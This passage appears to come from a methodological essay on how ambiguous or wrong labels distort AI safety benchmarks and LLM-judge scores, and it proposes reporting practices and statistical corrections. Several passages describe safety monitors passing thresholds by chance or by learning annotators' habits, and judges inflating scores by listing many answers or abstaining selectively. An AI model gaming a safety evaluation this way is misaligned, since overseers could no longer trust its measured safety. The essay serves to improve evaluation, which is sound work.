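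Some of the corrections look right. For example, one benchmark had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Other data suggest that strict labelling is common. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people checked a model judge's verdicts on 152 replies. On average, they rated 12% of the replies judged unsafe as safe, and fewer than 2% of the replies judged safe as unsafe.

But the HaloGuard developers checked the labels against their own safety policy, which they had also used to create the guard's training data. If that policy is too lenient about some kind of harm, the guard will miss the harm and the reviewer will attribute the miss to a wrong label. The developers counted the 41 cases they judged ambiguous as failures, which is the cautious choice. I would still want a review by people outside the company who had not seen the guard's answers before accepting the 3.1% miss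 rate.

Errors in the other direction can penalise a sound system. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, whose grades are meant to inform decisions such as whether to release a system. An automatic evaluator decides which replies break the policy. The top grade, Excellent, requires violations in at most 0.1% of replies. The other grades are relative to a reference system's violation rate. Very Good means at most half that rate, and Poor means at least three times that rate.

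The jailbreak benchmark uses the same grades. On a human-labelled set, its evaluator missed 16.4% of violating replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. The replies in that set were unusually hard to judge, so the false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary replies. The table uses assumed rates of 16% for missed violations and 5% for false alarms.

| System | True violations | Grade deserved | Measured violations | Grade received |
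|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 1% | Very Good | 5.8% | Good |
| Reference | 4% | Good | 8.2% | Good |
| More dangerous | 16% | Poor | 17.6% | Fair |

The safer system's measured rate is 0.01 × 0.84 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.8%. That is 0.71 times the reference's measured rate, although the safer system's true rate is only a quarter of the reference's. In this example, false alarms pull every ratio towards 1, so the safer system's grade is one level too low and the dangerous system's is one level too high. This happens even though the same biased evaluator measures the reference, which MLCommons argues largely protects the grades.

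Missing an unsafe transcript and raising a false alarm seldom do equal harm. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a transcript is worth flagging whenever the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A majority vote sets the threshold at 50%, which makes sense only if both mistakes are equally harmful. However, the share of annotators who say "unsafe" is a fair estimate of that chance only when they disagree about facts, not values.

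Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, likewise treat the cutoff as a policy decision, and show that the label also depends on how raters are asked. Suppose 30% of raters consider a comment toxic, 40% consider it harmless, and 30% think either answer is reasonable. If raters must pick one answer and the undecided all choose "harmless", only 30% vote "toxic", so the comment counts as harmless under a 50% cutoff. If raters may select every reasonable answer, 60% include "toxic", and the comment counts as toxic. In their experiment on toxic comments, the judge model chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer.

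### Release thresholds above the ceiling

A release threshold is misleading if even a perfect system would be expected to fail it. With the 5% false-alarm rate assumed above, a system that never broke the policy would appear to break it in 5% of its replies, 50 times the limit for an Excellent grade. The system would be expected to earn that grade only if the evaluator wrongly flagged at most one in 1,000 acceptable replies.

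Ambiguous labels can make a monitor fail a safety benchmark even if it judges every clear case correctly. Suppose a company will use a monitor only if it matches at least 95% of the labels on 100 transcripts. Eighty transcripts are clear, and annotators are evenly split on the other 20, so each of those 20 labels is effectively a coin toss. A monitor that judges every clear transcript correctly will match all 80 clear labels and, on average, 10 of the ambiguous ones, so the ceiling on its expected score is 90%. It will reach 95% only if it matches at least 15 of the 20 ambiguous labels, which happens about 2% of the time.

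The company could pass such a threshold by testing enough monitors, even if none was safer than the others. If it tried 50 monitors that were all perfect on the clear transcripts but answered the contested ones independently, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one passed. Retraining on similar labels could also raise the score by teaching the monitor the annotators' habits.

Lowering the threshold to 85% could allow a monitor to meet it on average while wrongly flagging five clearly harmless transcripts or missing five clear attacks.

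## How should a benchmark report and correct for ambiguous labels?

A single accuracy figure mixes clear cases with contested ones, so a passing score can hide clear mistakes, as in the last example. Benchmark makers can prevent much of this by publishing more of the information they already collect about their labels. They can also correct a score for wrong labels, but the right correction depends on how often judges repeat the annotators' mistakes.

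### What to publish

A benchmark should publish six things, roughly in the order in which its makers would produce them:

1. Every annotator's label for every run, with a description of who the annotators were.
2. Agreement between annotators before any discussion, both raw and as kappa.
3. An estimate of the ceiling, with an interval.
4. The score of a person who had no part in making the reference labels, under the same rules as the models.
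5. Separate scores for clear and contested runs.
6. The scores of simple rules that never read the run.

A benchmark should first report each annotator's labels, because much of the other reporting and correction depends on them. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tried to compare two groups of annotators on four datasets of human preferences between models' answers, but could do so on only two, because one of the others had a single annotator per conversation and the other had published only combined scores. In failure attribution, MP-Bench keeps all three annotators' labels, while Who&When and TraceElephant have one final answer per run.

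A benchmark should describe its annotators because another group might have given different labels. Jha had three language models judge comparisons that a group of crowdworkers and a group of screened experts also judged. All three models agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which annotators the benchmark used.

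LongRCA, TraceElephant and *CUADebug* all report how much their annotators agreed before resolving their differences. Reporting agreement separately for each question also helps. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two people check 200 failed agent runs for 12 kinds of failure. They published an overall kappa of 0.66 and a kappa for each kind, and their main chart merges the six kinds with a kappa below 0.5 into one category.

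A benchmark should report the ceiling with an interval because annotator agreement is estimated from a sample. On LongRCA, allowing for this sampling error widens the range for the ceiling on one annotator's labels from 40–64% to about 35–68%. The wider range is still well above the best method's score.

*ATBench* comes close to the fourth item, because people who had not made its labels answered the same questions as the models on a sample of its unsafe runs. A benchmark with only three annotators could instead score each annotator against the other two. It should then score the models against the same pairs.

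Benchmark makers should decide which runs are contested from the human labels alone, before anyone looks at the models' answers. Separate scores for contested and uncontested runs are useful because a combined score can hide a large difference between them, as it did for GPT-5 in Ma and colleagues' review of Who&When. Many benchmarks drop contested runs instead. LongRCA removed its ambiguous runs, and publishing them as a separate set would let readers see how judges handle them.

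Hard cases need extra care because a benchmark fault can make a case look hard. To build Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult agent tasks, Shi and colleagues began with tasks that three leading models completed in at most a third of their attempts. Reviewers then rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One task's tests required exact log messages that the instructions never mentioned. In the final review, people looked for attempts that were wrongly passed as well as those wrongly failed.

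For the last item, LongRCA gives the score for a rule that always names each source's most common role. On one of its five sources, that rule and the best method both scored 82.4%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend testing whether a judge's lead over the best fixed-position rule could be due to chance, correcting for multiple comparisons. Six of their 30 comparisons passed this test, all of them on mathematical solutions rather than agent runs. Where reruns are possible, they also recommend that benchmarks report the share of failures in which replay confirms a decisive step.

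### Correcting a score for wrong labels

Suppose the labels answer a yes/no question, such as whether the planner was at fault, and a share e of them are wrong. Let T be the judge's true accuracy. The judge can match a label because both are right or because both are wrong. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the label errors, then

score = T(1 − e) + (1 − T)e

and solving for T gives

T = (score − e) / (1 − 2e)

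If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score 90%, which is the ceiling. A judge that scores 80% has a true accuracy of 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5%.

This is a simple case of the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, which lets right and wrong answers have different chances of being marked incorrectly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to models that grade other models' answers, and notes that researchers typically report scores from such evaluations without an interval.

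The yes/no formula does not work for step labels. A mistaken judge and a mistaken annotator will seldom choose the same wrong step out of a hundred by chance, so the second term nearly disappears and T is about score / (1 − e). If 10% of LongRCA's labels were wrong, this correction would raise the best method's score from 24.1% to 26.8%. The yes/no formula would wrongly lower it to 17.6%.

### When judges repeat the annotators' mistakes

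Independence is a strong assumption, because an error that annotators overlook is probably also hard for a judge to notice. Without it, the label error rate e only limits true accuracy to between score − e and score + e. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong and a judge matches 80 of the 100. If it repeated all 10 wrong labels, it was right 70 times. If it gave the right answer on all 10, those answers were marked wrong, and it was right 90 times. Its true accuracy is therefore between 70% and 90%.

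The corrected figure of 87.5% is near the top of that range. If the judge repeated five of the 10 wrong labels, its true accuracy would equal the 80% it scored, and if it repeated more than five, its true accuracy would be lower. An auditor who finds a wrong label should therefore also record the judge's answer.

The error rate is itself an estimate. An audit that finds 10 errors in 100 randomly chosen labels is consistent with a true rate of roughly 5.5% to 17.4%. For a raw score of 80%, that uncertainty has these effects:

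| True error rate | Ceiling | Accuracy if errors are independent | Range without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 94.5% | 83.7% | 74.5–85.5% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 70.0–90.0% |
| 17.4% | 82.6% | 96.0% | 62.6–97.4% |

Checking 400 labels and finding 40 errors would narrow the independent estimate to between 85% and 91%, before allowing for random variation in the judge's own score. A larger audit would narrow the range in the last column much less, because that range stays wide even when the error rate is known precisely.

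The correction also becomes unstable as labels get worse, because 1 − 2e approaches zero. With an error rate of 30%, a score of 80% would be corrected to 125%. An impossible result like this is a sign that the error rate was overestimated or that the judge shares the annotators' mistakes.

Comparisons between judges are even less reliable. Suppose 10 of 100 yes/no labels are wrong. Judge A is right on 84 runs and repeats one of the wrong labels, while judge B is right on 80 and repeats five. A scores 76 and B scores 80, so the less accurate judge is ahead. Applying the same correction to both scores widens B's false lead from four points to five.

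Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of such a reversal. Language models graded biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured the graders' quality with Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. For labels with the same error rate e in both directions, J is 1 − 2e. One grader had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before applying one correction to both.

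### Combining a small expert check with many cheap labels

An expert audit can also show directly how often the judge was right, which removes the need to assume anything about shared mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, the method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed, combines a small set of trusted labels with a large set of cheap ones. For a judge's accuracy, the calculation is

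estimate = score on the unchecked runs − (score on the checked runs − accuracy according to the experts)

The part in brackets measures how much the cheap labels overstate the judge's accuracy.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,100 failed runs, and experts relabel a random 100. The judge matches the original labels on 80% of the other 1,000 runs and on 81 of the 100 relabeled runs. The experts find that two of those 81 matches were wrong and that seven of the 19 answers marked wrong were right. The judge was therefore right on 81 − 2 + 7 = 86 of the relabeled runs, five points more than the original labels showed. Adding those five points to the 80% gives an estimated accuracy of 85%.

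The 95% interval is

±1.96 × √(variance of the corrections / 100 + variance of the original marks / 1,000)

which comes to ±6.3 points. Using only the 100 expert labels would give 86% ± 6.8, so in this example the extra 1,000 runs barely help. They would help more if the experts had changed fewer marks.

When the cheap labels are poor, the interval can even be wider than with the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the cheap labels a weight λ that depends on how informative they are:

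estimate = accuracy according to the experts + λ × (score on the unchecked runs − score on the checked runs)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the cheap labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The best λ in the example is about 0.55, which gives 85.4% ± 5.1. Experts working alone would have to check about 175 runs to be as precise.

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that even the original method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. However, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that methods like these can at most halve the number of expert labels needed when a grader is only as accurate as the model it grades.

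Expert labels are easier to reuse in failure attribution than in free-text grading. Once an expert has identified the responsible step in a failed run, the benchmark can use that label to evaluate every judge that reads the run. When a model grades free-text answers, experts have to check new answers from every new model.

The experts must choose which runs to check at random. If they start with suspicious labels, the checked runs will not represent the rest. Most versions of the method also do not allow earlier findings to guide which runs are checked later, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes some extensions that do. The judge must not have trained on the checked runs either. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing these runs makes the errors look too small and the intervals too narrow.

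More fundamentally, the method treats the experts' answer as the truth. If two steps are equally defensible and the experts prefer one, the corrected score only measures agreement with their preference, however precise it is. For those runs, the benchmark's designers have to decide what kind of answer should get credit.

### Scoring contested runs

Suppose again that 60% of annotators would blame the hotel searcher, 30% the planner and 10% the checker, and that the reference label is the searcher. The table compares five scoring rules. The soft-label rule gives credit equal to the share of annotators who chose the answer. The last rule deducts a point for a wrong answer but nothing for declining to answer.

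| Judge's answer | Single label | Any accepted answer | Within one step | Soft label | Abstention allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (step 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Searcher (step 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Checker (step 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Writer (step 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When several answers are defensible, scoring against a single label is simple, but it rewards a judge for learning which answer the annotators prefer. For example, a judge trained on the benchmark's labels might learn to blame whichever agent first reports a wrong figure, which would raise its score without making it better at diagnosis.

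Accepting any annotator's answer avoids penalizing a judge for a reasonable choice. But if the judge may give several answers, it can raise its score by listing every suspicious step. Adding annotators can also raise every judge's score. In the hotel run, a person would match one other annotator 46% of the time, at least one of two others 68% of the time, and at least one of ten others 96% of the time, without being any better at finding the error. A judge's score under this rule therefore means little without a human score under the same rule.

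A tolerance window gives the same credit as the accepted-answer rule here only because the three defensible steps are next to each other. On LongRCA, annotators who blamed different roles usually chose steps far apart, so a narrow window would usually not cover both. On short logs, a window can give far too much credit. The CaptainAgent logs in Who&When have five to ten steps, so with a tolerance of five steps, a judge could score 100% by always naming step 5.

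Soft labels make the most use of disagreement, especially if the judge can divide its answer too. If the score is one minus half the Manhattan distance between the judge's split and the soft label, a judge that gives the searcher 50%, the planner 40% and the checker 10% would earn 0.9. For a judge that names one step, this formula gives the credits in the table. A judge can still earn credit by predicting the same typical split for every run, so the benchmark should report what a constant prediction scores. With only three annotators, the soft label would miss the 10% who blame the checker 73% of the time.

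A benchmark can let a judge abstain when it is unsure. With the penalty in the table, answering is worthwhile only when the judge has more than a 50% chance of matching the label. If the benchmark instead reports accuracy only on the runs that the judge answered, a judge can get a perfect score by answering one easy run, so the benchmark also has to report the share of runs answered. An abstention also doesn't show whether the judge found two good answers or none, unless the judge can specify which.

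Every scoring rule has a weakness, so it makes sense to use more than one. The single-label score allows comparison with older results, and a soft-label score on the contested runs shows whether the judge identifies the same alternatives as people do. The benchmark's makers should choose the rules before they see any results, so that they can't pick whichever favours their own method.

### Why rankings can survive

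A developer choosing between two judges may only need to know which is better, and that ranking can be much more reliable than the scores. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues redrew LongRCA's labels 10,000 times from individual annotators' answers, their own method had higher exact-step accuracy than the other five every time. Its lead over the next best method averaged 5.9 points and was between 3.1 and 8.8 points in 95% of the redraws.

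All six methods kept their order in 98.4% of the redraws. When an answer within five steps of the label counted as correct, the top method stayed first in 99.7% of redraws, but the full order held in only 72.2%. Several of the weaker methods scored within a few points of one another under this rule, so small changes in the labels could reorder them.

Rankings can stay correct despite random label errors because the errors affect every score in the same way. With yes/no labels and a 10% error rate, judges with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 82% and 74%. The better judge is still ahead, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8 and is harder to detect. If the two judges read separate sets of runs, the benchmark would need about twice as many runs to distinguish them as reliably.

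*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) found this pattern when it measured how strongly language models respond to evidence and how much evidence they need before acting. When the researchers added annotation errors at the rate they had observed, the model rankings still correlated above 0.98 with the originals. But the errors lowered every model's estimated threshold, which made the models look readier to act.

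Redrawing labels from one group of annotators cannot show how a different group would have ranked the models. Jha tested whether the choice of group changed the ranking, using 2,885 comparisons where two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers did too. The experts and the crowdworkers reached different verdicts on 23.6% and named opposite winners on 9.2%, but the six models ranked in the same order under both groups' labels.

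That result was partly luck, because two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of changing places. The chance of any change in the ranking was 28%. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of scores, it would be 86%, and with 20 models a change would be almost certain. Roughly, for this dataset, any two models less than 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of changing places when the annotators changed.

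Benchmarks can report this kind of stability. *STABLEVAL* (2026) proposes ranking the systems again with random subsets of the annotators and measuring how consistent the order is. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark of whether generated videos obey physics, gives separate intervals for the variation due to the choice of prompts and of annotators. Dropping 30% of its annotators typically changed a model's score by 0.03 on a five-point scale, while cutting the group to 20 people changed it by 0.20.

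None of these checks protects a ranking from errors that favour one model. Northcutt and colleagues gradually removed correctly labelled images from two test sets to raise the share of wrong labels. As that share rose, the model that scored highest on the original labels became less likely to be the best on the corrected labels.

A ranking can also depend on which failures the benchmark contains, even if every label is right. On AFTraj, Xu and Gao found that a small trained classifier beat the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 62.0% to 60.7%, but only because inserted errors make up 66.3% of the test. DeepSeek would rank first if that share were below 63.0%.
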